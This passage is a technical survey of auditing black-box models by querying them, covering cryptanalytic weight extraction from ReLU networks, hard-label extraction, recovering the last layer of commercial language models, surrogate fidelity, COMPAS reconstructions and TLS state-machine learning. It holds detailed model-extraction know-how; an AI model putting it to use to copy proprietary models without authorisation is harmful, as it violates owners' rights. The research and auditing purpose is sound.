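Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, and each bend occurs where some neuron switches on or off. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) showed that the arrangement of these bends reveals the network's structure. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used the same principle to recover the weights of deeper networks.

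To find a bend, the auditor measures the slope of the output at points along a straight line through the input space. If the slope differs between two points, at least one bend lies between them. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes how a binary search then locates one.

Suppose the network contains a neuron that computes max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ − 2), and the output layer multiplies the result by 0.3. When this neuron switches on, the slope of the output changes by 0.3 in the x₁ direction and by −0.6 in the x₂ direction. The auditor doesn't know the factor 0.3, but dividing the second change by the first gives −2, which is also the ratio of the neuron's second weight to its first. If the bend passes through x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0, the weighted sum plus the constant must be zero there, so the constant is −2 times the first weight.

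The auditor still lacks the size of the weights and their sign. The size doesn't matter, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. The sign determines on which side of the bend the neuron is active. To find it, the auditor starts at the bend and takes a small step that changes only this neuron's weighted sum. The output changes if the step is towards the active side and stays the same otherwise.

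After recovering the first layer, the auditor can calculate that layer's output for any input, and uses this to recover the second layer in the same way. The auditor repeats this until only the final, linear layer is left, then solves for it with linear equations.

Measuring the slope in every direction takes a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs, d. Some explanation tools avoid this by returning gradients, each of which lists all d slopes. For a linear function, one gradient contains all the weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) proved in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that on the order of h·log h gradient queries are enough for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of h neurons, regardless of the number of inputs. Each time the auditor crosses a bend created by a neuron, the gradient changes by a multiple of that neuron's whole weight vector.

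### How large a network researchers have recovered

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, or roughly 30 per parameter. But the time their method needed to find the signs of the weights grew exponentially with the number of neurons, which limited it to about three layers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a faster way to find the signs. Its largest example had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but the researchers assumed they already knew the sizes of all the weights.

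In *Navigating the Deep* (2025), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues were the first to recover networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone. Each layer had only eight neurons. Recovering a digit-recognition network took 1 hour 47 minutes and about 300 million queries, which is more than 40,000 for each of the network's roughly 6,800 parameters. A similar network for colour images, with 3,072 inputs instead of 784, took over 900 million queries. When they doubled the width of the digit network to 16 neurons per layer, recovery failed at the seventh layer.

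Even the successful copies were incomplete. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues recovered 99.7% of the weights that could affect the digit network's output, but the network's first layer, which is the easiest to recover, contains over 90% of all the weights. The few weights missing from deeper layers affected a quarter of the input space. On the rest, the copy's output was within 0.003% of the original's. Extra queries found only some of the missing weights. The method cannot recover the weight connecting two neurons if the second never switches on or off while the first is active, even if both are active for some inputs.

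Work in 2026 removed some of the assumptions behind earlier methods, including that the auditor knows the number of layers and neurons in advance. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, until a quantity they monitor drops sharply, which indicates that the guess is right. On a small network with three hidden layers, this took about 280,000 queries, almost the same number as the older method that is given the layout. Their largest published example, a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, took 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, did the same for convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights across a whole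 image. They recovered a small one in under three minutes with about 1.5 million queries.

The methods also used to depend on sharp bends in a neuron's response, so they didn't work for neurons with a smooth response, such as the sigmoid. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extended them to the sigmoid, GELU and SiLU, and concluded that smoothness offers no effective protection.

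Numerical precision still limits query-based reconstruction. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues assume in their experiments that the auditor sees the full numerical output, computed at 64-bit precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of extraction by measuring a device's power use, notes that the query-based methods don't apply to its own larger convolutional models, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

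### ReLU networks with labels only

When the network returns only a label, the auditor can't measure slopes, so they have to look for places where the boundary between two labels changes direction, because a neuron switches on or off there. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first method of this kind for ReLU networks and tested it on networks with up to 100,000 parameters.

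A method published in 2025 was claimed to do this in polynomial time, meaning that its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this. The argument for the method assumed that every neuron is on for half of all inputs and off for the other half. In real networks, some neurons are almost always on. The auditor rarely sees them switch, and they distort what it learns about the others. The proposed remedy is a copy that treats these neurons as permanently on, and the almost inactive ones as permanently off. If the copy treats n neurons as always on and m as always off, and each leaves its usual state on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the copy is correct on at least a fraction 1 − (n + m)ε of inputs. With 20 such neurons in total and ε = 0.001, that is 98%.

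*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete recoveries in practice of networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports recovering the two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic digit-recognition network, from about 2.1 billion labels in under 13 hours.

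An auditor would find it hard to make this many queries. At Google's minimum price from 2016, 300 million queries would cost about $150,000 and 2.1 billion about $1 million, compared with about $1.50 for the direct estimate of the demographic parity gap. The researchers could also submit any inputs they liked. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues searched for bends among inputs with values between -1,000 and 1,000, and a service that accepts only plausible loan applications would reject most of these. The reported 98% agreement was also measured on random noise. The copy may match the original more or less often on actual applicants, so the auditor would have to measure its fidelity on them separately.

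### Language models

The building block of most current language models is the attention head, which combines information from different positions in a text. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that an auditor can recover the parameters of a single head from its numerical outputs. According to *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), this takes on the order of d² queries when the head works with vectors of length d. The head's parameters include a d × d table of weights, so the number of queries is roughly proportional to the number of unknowns. Real models combine many heads in many layers, and no comparable result covers a complete model of that kind.

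Another approach ignores the parameters and learns only the probabilities. Imagine a table with one row for every possible beginning of a text and one column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The table is far too large to write down, but it may have a low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of a few reference rows. Suppose there are two reference rows, and every other row is a weighted average of them:

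| Beginning | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 | Continuation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B (reference) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Once the auditor knows rows A and B, it needs only the first entry of row C. That entry is 0.40, halfway between 0.60 and 0.20, so the other three entries must also be halfway between those of rows A and B.

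*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves that an auditor can efficiently learn any low-rank language model if it can choose the beginning of a text and see how the model continues it. The class includes hidden Markov models, in which a limited number of hidden states determines what comes next. The main difficulty is that small errors can compound over the length of a text. The algorithm selects reference rows that can be combined to express all the others without large coefficients, and it corrects the estimated probabilities at every step.

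Modern language models don't fit this description well, but their logits come closer. A logit is the raw score for a token before the model converts scores into probabilities. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) assumes only that the corresponding table of logits has approximately low rank. It proves that an auditor who can query logits can learn a close approximation of the model, with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The auditor needs queries because even a model with a logit rank of two can express a problem called noisy parity, which researchers believe no efficient method can learn from sample texts alone. The result doesn't establish what copying a commercial model would cost, and a polynomial number of queries can still be too expensive.

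*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows how to recover the last layer of a commercial language model. This layer converts an internal vector of perhaps 2,000 numbers into logits for tens of thousands of tokens. However many texts the auditor submits, the resulting lists of logits can have only as many independent directions as the internal vector has entries. Counting these directions gives the vector's length, and the directions themselves give the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the outputs. For under $20, the researchers recovered this layer for two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, whose internal vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries. They also determined the vector length of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. The other layers, which do most of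 the computation, stayed unknown, so an auditor couldn't use the result to predict the model's answers.

### Models that queries cannot recover

Some networks take too many queries to reconstruct exactly, however the auditor chooses the queries. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network that outputs zero almost everywhere. Three ReLU neurons can produce a spike at one value of one feature, so 3k neurons can detect one value in each of k features. A second layer can then produce a nonzero output only when all k values occur together. If each feature has p possible values, the auditor may need on the order of pᵏ queries to find that combination. For four features with 256 values each, that is about 4.3 billion queries.

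The same paper proves that deciding whether two networks compute the same function, given the weights of both, is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. It is the usual reference for the broader claim that exact extraction is NP-hard, but the problem it analyzes involves no queries. The result means that an auditor may recover a network correctly and still have no efficient general way to prove that the copy is exact. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't conflict with successful recoveries of ordinary trained networks.

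Cryptography provides a stronger obstacle. A pseudorandom function uses a short secret key to produce answers that look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. No efficient method can predict its answers to new inputs, even after many queries of the auditor's choice. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed how to build such a function from standard cryptographic assumptions. It is easy enough to compute that a neural network of moderate size can do it.

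Suppose a lender used such a function to approve 60% of one group and 40% of the other, apparently at random. No efficient auditor could predict individual decisions with much more than 60% accuracy. The most accurate surrogate would approve everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, so the plug-in estimate of the gap in approval rates would be 1.00 instead of 0.20. The auditor could still estimate the gap directly to within 0.05 with 2,952 queries.

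### Query costs by model and answer type

The single query in the first row and all the formulas are proven bounds. The other numbers are the costs of published experiments.

| Model | What the auditor receives | Queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | label and closest counterfactual | 1, to audit feature sensitivity | Yadav and colleagues |
| Logistic regression with d features | score | d + 1 | Tramèr and colleagues |
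| Linear classifier with d features | label | order d·log(1/ε) | Yadav and colleagues |
| Decision tree with V nodes | label and path | order V, to audit feature sensitivity | Yadav and colleagues |
| Decision tree for a survey on steak | label and confidence score | 4,013 | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Finite-state machine with n states and k inputs | yes or no, plus counterexamples of length up to m | order k·m·n², plus up to n equivalence queries | Angluin |
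| ReLU network, one hidden layer of h neurons | gradient | order h·log h | Milli and colleagues |
| ReLU network, two hidden layers of 64 neurons | full numerical output | 8.4 million | Shen and colleagues |
| ReLU network, eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | full numerical output | 300 million, for three quarters of the input space | Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues |
| Small convolutional network | full numerical output | 1.5 million | Liu, Ma and colleagues |
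| Convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | label | 2.1 billion | *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* |
| Single attention head with vectors of length d | numerical output | order d² | *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* |
| Language model with low logit rank | logits | polynomial in rank, vocabulary and text length | *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* |
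| Network that reacts to one combination of k features with p values each | full numerical output | order pᵏ | Jagielski and colleagues |

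## Approximate copies and the audits made with them

An auditor who can't afford an exact copy can train a surrogate that gives the audited model's answer most of the time. This takes four steps:

1. Choose inputs and query the audited model on them.
2. Choose a surrogate class, such as decision trees with at most 31 nodes.
3. Fit the surrogate to the answers, in the same way as one would fit a model to real outcomes.
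4. Query the audited model on new inputs that played no part in the first three steps, and count how often the surrogate agrees.

The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs in the last step on which it agrees with the original model. These inputs must be new because a flexible surrogate can memorise its training answers without being able to predict others. This check also uses queries. If the surrogate agrees with the lender on 950 of 1,000 randomly drawn applicants, its fidelity is 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points.

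### Fidelity is not accuracy

Fidelity is how often the surrogate agrees with the lender's model, while accuracy is how often a model correctly predicts what happened. If the lender's model predicts repayment correctly for 80% of applicants, a surrogate with 95% fidelity will be right for between 75% and 85%. An auditor could also train a model on repayment records and reach 80% accuracy, but this model might be a poor copy of the lender's, disagreeing with it on as many as 40% of applicants.

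High fidelity can also be uninformative. If the lender approves 90% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90%. The auditor should compare the result with this baseline and measure fidelity separately for approvals, refusals and each group.

A small difference in fidelity between two copies can mean a large difference in how well they perform. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) used decision trees to copy a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. One tree chose the same action as the controller in 86.8% of test states, and another did so in 83.8%. But when the trees had to balance the pole themselves, the first earned a reward of 190 and the second earned 35.6, compared with the controller's 200.

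Measured agreement also depends on what counts as a match. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, copied a power-grid controller with a decision tree of 199 nodes. The tree matched the controller's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, but agreement rose to 99.9% when they counted a match anywhere in the top three. A bigger surrogate isn't always a better copy, since a random forest with 190,628 nodes matched the preferred action in only 63.3% of test states.

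### What choosing the inputs saves

In *Marich*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Karmakar and Basu (2023) describe a way to choose queries when the model returns only labels. Marich starts with n₀ random queries to the target model and trains a first copy on the answers. In each later round, it reduces a large public dataset to a small batch of queries:

1. It keeps the B inputs about which the current copy is least certain, meaning that the copy's predicted probabilities are spread most evenly over the possible labels.
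2. It groups these inputs by how the copy's uncertainty changes around them, and keeps a varied share γ₁.
3. Of these, it keeps the share γ₂ that lies closest to earlier queries on which the copy is still most wrong.

After three selection steps, the method queries the target model and retrains the copy. The selection steps use the copy and earlier answers, so they require no queries, and T rounds take n₀ + γ₁γ₂BT queries in total.

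Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with five other ways of choosing the same number of queries, including random selection. The last column below follows from the two accuracies. If the target is right on 90.8% of images and the copy on 74.0%, they must disagree on at least 16.8% of them.

| Target model | Queries | Target's accuracy | Marich copy's accuracy | Best rival copy's accuracy | Highest possible fidelity |
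|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 1,863 | 90.8% | 74.0% | 52.6% | 83% |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 6,317 | 94.8% | 86.8% | 82.5% | 92% |
| ResNet, small photographs | 8,429 | 91.8% | 56.1% | 40.7% | 64% |
| BERT, news articles | 1,070 | 98.7% | 87.0% | 76.4% | 88% |

Active selection clearly helps, but most of these copies would be too rough for an audit. The researchers worked under hard conditions, however, querying the two digit models with pictures of letters and copying the ResNet with a different kind of network. An auditor who has records of real applicants starts from a better position.

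Marich selects inputs that are difficult for the copy, so the auditor has to measure fidelity on a separate random sample.

More recent work on language models suggests that even a good surrogate may become accurate only late in an audit. Hartmann and colleagues trained a BERT surrogate to imitate their hate-speech classifier. The surrogate's estimate of the difference between two groups matched the classifier's only after about 500 to 750 queries, at least half of the 1,000 queries they used as an example budget. They therefore used the surrogate only to pick a varied set of queries.

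### Surrogates that people can read

If the surrogate is simple enough, such as a small decision tree, the auditor can read it as well as run it. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN in 1995, which was an early method for extracting trees from neural networks.

Decision trees are easy to read, but each split leaves less data for choosing the next one. A 31-node tree with 16 leaves divides 569 patients into groups averaging about 36, too few to choose further splits reliably. Bastani and colleagues solved this by generating new inputs and querying the model on them. They used the existing records to estimate how the features were distributed. At each branch, they sampled as many inputs as they needed that met all the conditions leading there, and chose the split that best separated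 the model's outputs.

They scored their trees against the original model's answers using F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Their tree copying a random forest that classified wines scored 0.938, compared with 0.890 for a tree that used only the existing records. On breast cancer data, the scores were 0.957 and 0.945. They also proved that with enough samples their tree converges to the tree the same branch-by-branch procedure would build with unlimited data, though that tree may still be too simple to match the model.

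The extracted trees exposed faults in the models. Bastani and colleagues trained forests to predict whether cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time until it returned as an input. This input appeared in all ten extracted trees and was at the top of six.

Gender was harder to detect. The researchers trained ten forests to predict students' grades on a 20-point scale, and gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees. The average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points in those seven forests and by 0.11 to 0.32 points in the other three. An auditor who read only the trees would have wrongly concluded that those three forests' predictions did not differ by gender.

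Where gender did appear, the tree showed which students it affected. In five of the seven trees, these were students with low grades in another class. In the two trees with the largest effects, a subgroup of less than 40% of students accounted for about two thirds of the overall difference. Averaging over all students would have missed this.

### A language model as the auditor

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built the surrogates. GPT-6 Astra audited 32 models that predicted death or dependency after a stroke, three times each. Liu and Yang had planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as an underestimated risk for one subgroup. They did not tell GPT-6 Astra about the flaws and gave it access only to the models' predictions.

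Its surrogates were sums of simple terms, with a median of 128. They reproduced the models' log-odds with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 would be a perfect copy. A surrogate with 42 terms that an analyst had specified reached 0.959. Neural networks were the hardest to copy, at 0.941. GPT-6 Astra could also inspect the weights of two networks, but the average for those two was only slightly higher with the weights (0.951) than without (0.947).

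A surrogate can have a high R² without reproducing a flaw in the original model. Suppose a model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a flaw lowers them by 1.0 for 6% of patients. A surrogate that misses the flaw completely but is otherwise perfect still has an R² of about 0.97.

GPT-6 Astra nevertheless found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script that Liu and Yang had written with the three kinds of flaw in mind found all 24 flaws. False alarms were a bigger problem than missed flaws. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% were not confirmed in the audited model. Most of these were present but too small to count, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't there.

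The same study shows why a faithful copy isn't a source of medical knowledge. From the models without planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships that a doctor wouldn't expect. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features.

### Comparing a copy with real outcomes

Sometimes the auditor has no query access, only records that contain the model's past scores and what happened afterwards. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a method for this case. They train one transparent model to predict the scores (the mimic model) and another to predict the real outcomes (the outcome model). Both use the same records, features and model class:

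prediction = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each hᵢ is a curve that gives one feature's contribution, and each hᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. For yes/no outcomes, the sum gives the log-odds. Because the contributions add up, the auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic model's. If the difference is clearly above zero at age 30, 30-year-olds are scored as riskier than the outcomes justify. Before training, Tan and colleagues rescale the scores where necessary so that both models use the same scale.

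The method can mislead if the owner's model uses inputs that the records lack. Tan and colleagues therefore check whether the mimic model and the outcome model make large errors on the same people. If a missing input affects both the scores and the outcomes, their errors should be correlated. They applied the method to four systems:

| System | Score range | Typical error of the mimic model | Correlation of errors (95% interval) |
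|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, risk of reoffending | 1 to 10 | 2.01 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club, loan risk | 2 to 36 | 2.60 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Chicago police, risk of involvement in a shooting | 0 to 500 | 17.2 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Stop-and-Frisk, weapon possession | 0 to 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Two of the systems served as tests. The Stop-and-Frisk score has a public formula with weights of 3, 1 and 1, and the mimic model recovered all three. The Chicago police had said which eight of the 16 recorded features their score used, and the mimic model gave weight only to those eight. The unused features included race and sex.

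Among Lending Club borrowers, having a mortgage in 2007 and 2008 raised the real risk of default more than it raised the company's risk ratings. Tan and colleagues suggest the company may have been slow to update its model during the housing crisis.

COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to assess defendants. Its mimic model matched the outcomes on how risk varied with the number of previous offences. But it rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes supported. It also overstated women's risk and understated men's. Tan and colleagues didn't claim to know why. These findings call for caution because the mimic model was typically off by two points on a ten-point scale, and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so the problem was probably missing inputs rather than too little data.

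### What existing records can't tell the auditor

Tan and colleagues, and the researchers who later tried to rebuild COMPAS, relied on scores that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained through a public records request to Broward County, Florida. None of them sent COMPAS chosen queries. Auditors who use such records pay no query charges, and the model's owner can't tailor the answers to an audit that hasn't been planned yet.

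But the auditor can't fill gaps in the data. The COMPAS records cover fewer than 7,000 people, and only 0.5% of them, about 35, were over 70. The auditor also can't change one person's age and keep everything else fixed, so it is hard to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. Errors in the records carry over too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important data-processing mistake in the files that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years, and any outcome model trained on those files would reproduce it.

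### Rebuilding COMPAS from outside

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the COMPAS formula itself. The company's guide for practitioners described the violent-reoffending score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and scales for violence, previous noncompliance, and education and work. The general score has a similar form. But the researchers had none of the answers to the 12 questions about education and work or the ten about substance abuse.

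They got around this by looking only at the lowest score at each age. Age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that can lower a score. At any given age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone who was first arrested at that age and who scores zero on every other scale. That score then depends only on age. If the guide was right, these lowest scores should form a straight line.

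They formed a curve instead. For the general score, Rudin and colleagues estimated the contribution of age as

- −0.056 × age − 0.181 up to about 33,
- −0.033 × age − 0.961 from there to about 50, and
- −0.021 × age − 1.534 above that.

Going from 20 to 40 lowers the raw score by 0.98, while going from 40 to 60 lowers it by only 0.51.

ProPublica fitted a regression with three broad age groups and concluded that Black defendants got higher COMPAS scores even after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. In Broward County, race is correlated with age, so a model that handles age badly can wrongly attribute part of age's effect to race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the score and tried to predict the remainder. Their best model had a typical error of 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal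 history are known.

Northpointe (now equivant), the company behind COMPAS, replied that its guide gave only an informal description and didn't cover how the model transforms its variables. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues pointed out that this "informal description" was an equation. They took the reply as a sign that they were right about age. Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin's team switched to arrests, the pattern for criminal history became somewhat clearer.

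Critics often said that COMPAS used 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of these assess a defendant's needs and don't affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accepted in their rejoinder that the violent recidivism score uses at most 26 inputs.

Rudin and colleagues also criticised Tan and colleagues for fitting a mimic model to all the scores when so many inputs were missing. If age is correlated with the missing answers, the model's age curve includes their effect. This could explain why the two reconstructions differ for the youngest defendants. The mimic model assigns a low risk at 18 and 19, while the contribution of age in Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction is highest at those ages.

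The approach based on the lowest scores avoids this problem but needs other assumptions, including that someone at nearly every age scores zero even on the scales the researchers couldn't see. The researchers acknowledge that only the owner could verify the result. An auditor with query access could easily check it by submitting the same fictional defendant at every age from 18 to 70, with all other answers unchanged, which would trace the age curve in 53 queries.

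ProPublica's best-known finding, which it stresses in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, is that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have been labelled higher risk. ProPublica compared scores with outcomes, so the finding doesn't depend on any theory of the formula. Rudin and colleagues don't refute it, but they show that a model using only age would be just as unfair by the same measure.

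### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The main objection to simple surrogates is that they can match most of a model's decisions while relying on different features from the model. Suppose a lender refuses applicants with large debts, and most of these applicants live in a few postcodes. A surrogate that refuses everyone in those postcodes could match 95% of the lender's decisions, and an auditor who read it would wrongly accuse the lender of discriminating by address. If the lender used postcodes and the surrogate used debts, the auditor would wrongly clear the lender.

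This is a practical problem, because the COMPAS models with and without race fit the scores almost equally well. Rudin and colleagues also cite Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who looked among all the models that approximate COMPAS well for those that depend on race the most and the least. Reporting that range is more honest than interpreting a single surrogate.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes/no questions about short texts. It measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" and how much this changed when one sentence at a time was removed. For the median pair of models, one model's answers explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but for the effects of removing sentences the figure was only 45%. Part of the agreement on answers arose because both models were often right. Different companies had trained these models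 independently, so a surrogate trained on the audited model's own answers might do better.

This experiment also suggests a remedy. The auditor can test the reasons directly by changing one feature of an input, querying both models again, and checking whether the surrogate's answer changes in the same way as the audited model's. Chlenski and colleagues used 3,270 texts and 27,516 versions with a sentence removed, so testing the reasons took over nine times as many calls to each model as testing the answers alone.

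Rudin and colleagues argue that courts should use simple public models instead of trying to explain secret ones, because the simple models predict reoffending just as well. This is a strong argument about what courts should buy, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a model already in use.

The objection does not apply to an exact copy, which responds to every change of input as the original does. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that turns a forest of decision trees into one tree with identical outputs. But the method starts from the forest itself, so an auditor with only query access would first have to reconstruct the forest exactly.

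A less demanding solution is to treat the surrogate's results as leads and confirm them on the audited model. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes an audit that works this way. The audit queries the real hiring system twice per decision, once with the original application and once after neutralising features that may stand in for a protected characteristic, so auditing 1,000 decisions takes 2,000 queries. It flags a decision only if the outcome changes. A simple linear model helps explain the flag but isn't used to decide whether to raise it. The audit can still miss discrimination through a feature that nobody thought to include, whereas Tan and colleagues' method doesn't require the auditor to choose suspect features in advance.

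## What a copy shows the auditor and how its errors carry over

Once an auditor has a surrogate, running it uses no queries, so it can answer questions that came up after the audit began. Suppose the lender's auditor has only a sample of answers, collected by querying 3,000 applicants to estimate the gap between men and women, and the regulator then asks about applicants over 70. If they make up 2% of the sample, the auditor has 60 answers, enough to guarantee their approval rate only to within about ±0.18. With a surrogate, the auditor could run it on every available record of a person over 70.

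Some properties of a model depend on how its decisions differ between similar applications. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, by Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), covers two of them. Robustness concerns how often a slight change to the input changes the decision, and individual fairness concerns how often similar people get different decisions. A list of past decisions rarely contains two such applications, but the auditor can run both on a surrogate.

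An auditor can also search a surrogate for the worst case. If one in 100,000 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender gets different decisions, a random sample of 3,000 pairs has about a 3% chance of including such a pair. On a surrogate, the auditor can try millions of pairs and then check a suspicious one with two queries to the lender's model.

If the surrogate is simple enough, the auditor can prove a statement about all inputs. The lender in the earlier example approves anyone whose income is at least 20,000 plus twice their debts. Income has a positive weight in this rule, so a higher income can never turn an approval into a refusal. Sampled answers could not prove this without an assumption about the model, however many the auditor collected. The auditor can also see which features a simple surrogate uses, though the original may use different ones, as described above.

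Errors in the copy affect proofs and worst-case searches much more than they affect averages. A search for strange decisions may lead to the very inputs on which the copy is wrong. The auditor can check any violation found in the copy against the original model, but finding none in an approximate copy doesn't rule out violations in the original.

### Finding flaws in TLS by learning its state machines

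Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Before a client and a server exchange data, they complete a handshake. In the version relevant here, the client sends four handshake messages in a fixed order: ClientHello, ClientKeyExchange, ChangeCipherSpec (which switches on encryption) and Finished (which contains a keyed hash of the earlier messages). A server that accepts these messages in the wrong order may skip a security check.

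In 2015, de Ruiter and Poll, in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, learned how nine implementations react to messages in any order. They used a version of L*, the algorithm for learning finite-state machines, as follows:

1. They chose a list of eight messages and wrote a program that turns each one into real network traffic.
2. The learner sent sequences of these messages, resetting the server before each one, and built a machine that explained the replies.
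3. A second program tested the proposed machine on further sequences. If a reply differed from the prediction, the learner revised the machine and the tests began again.
4. When the tests found no more differences, the researchers inspected the machine by eye.

The tests in step 3 replace the teacher that L* assumes. They guarantee a correct copy only if the real machine has at most two more states than the learned one. This table shows some of the results, with each message sequence counted as one query:

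| Server | States | Time (h:mm) | Queries to learn | Queries to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 0:45 | 1,370 | 5,613 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 0:09 | 456 | 1,347 |
| Java (JSSE) 1.8.0_25 | 9 | 0:41 | 584 | 2,458 |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | 11 | 0:16 | 680 | 2,348 |
| RSA BSAFE for Java 6.1.1 | 6 | 0:18 | 392 | 517 |
| RSA BSAFE for C 4.0.4 | 9 | 8:16 | 584 | 26,353 |

Testing took more queries than learning in every case. De Ruiter and Poll reduced the number of test queries by not extending a sequence after the server had closed the connection, since every later reply would be the same. On GnuTLS 3.3.12, with a longer list of messages, this cut the number from 68,578 to 4,126. This method didn't help with RSA BSAFE for C, which leaves the connection open at the end.

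They found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations. The diagram for Java's server had two routes to a successful exchange of data, where there should have been one. On the second route, the client left out ChangeCipherSpec, and the server then accepted unencrypted data. Anyone on the network could have read and altered what the client sent.

In GnuTLS, the learner reached a set of extra states by sending a heartbeat, a message meant only to keep a connection alive. The heartbeat erased the server's record of the handshake so far. If both sides erased their records at the same moment, the final check would no longer cover the earlier messages, although de Ruiter and Poll thought an attacker might find the timing hard to arrange.

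In OpenSSL, a second ChangeCipherSpec after the handshake made the server use the same keys in both directions. The symptom, an odd error message, appeared only at the sixth message. The researchers had excluded heartbeats for OpenSSL, which left seven messages and 117,649 possible sequences of six. Learning and testing the state machine took 3,028 queries.

The developers fixed all three flaws. De Ruiter and Poll then learned models of newer versions of GnuTLS and Java's server and confirmed that the flaws were gone. The extra states in the GnuTLS model had disappeared.

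This audit worked without anyone suspecting heartbeats in advance, but the researchers still had to decide which behaviour was unwanted. The TLS specifications leave much of the error handling open, so every implementation had a different state machine, and most differences were harmless. De Ruiter and Poll note that the method would miss a deliberate backdoor that opens after the same message arrives 100 times, and mistakes in how a server reads the contents of a message.

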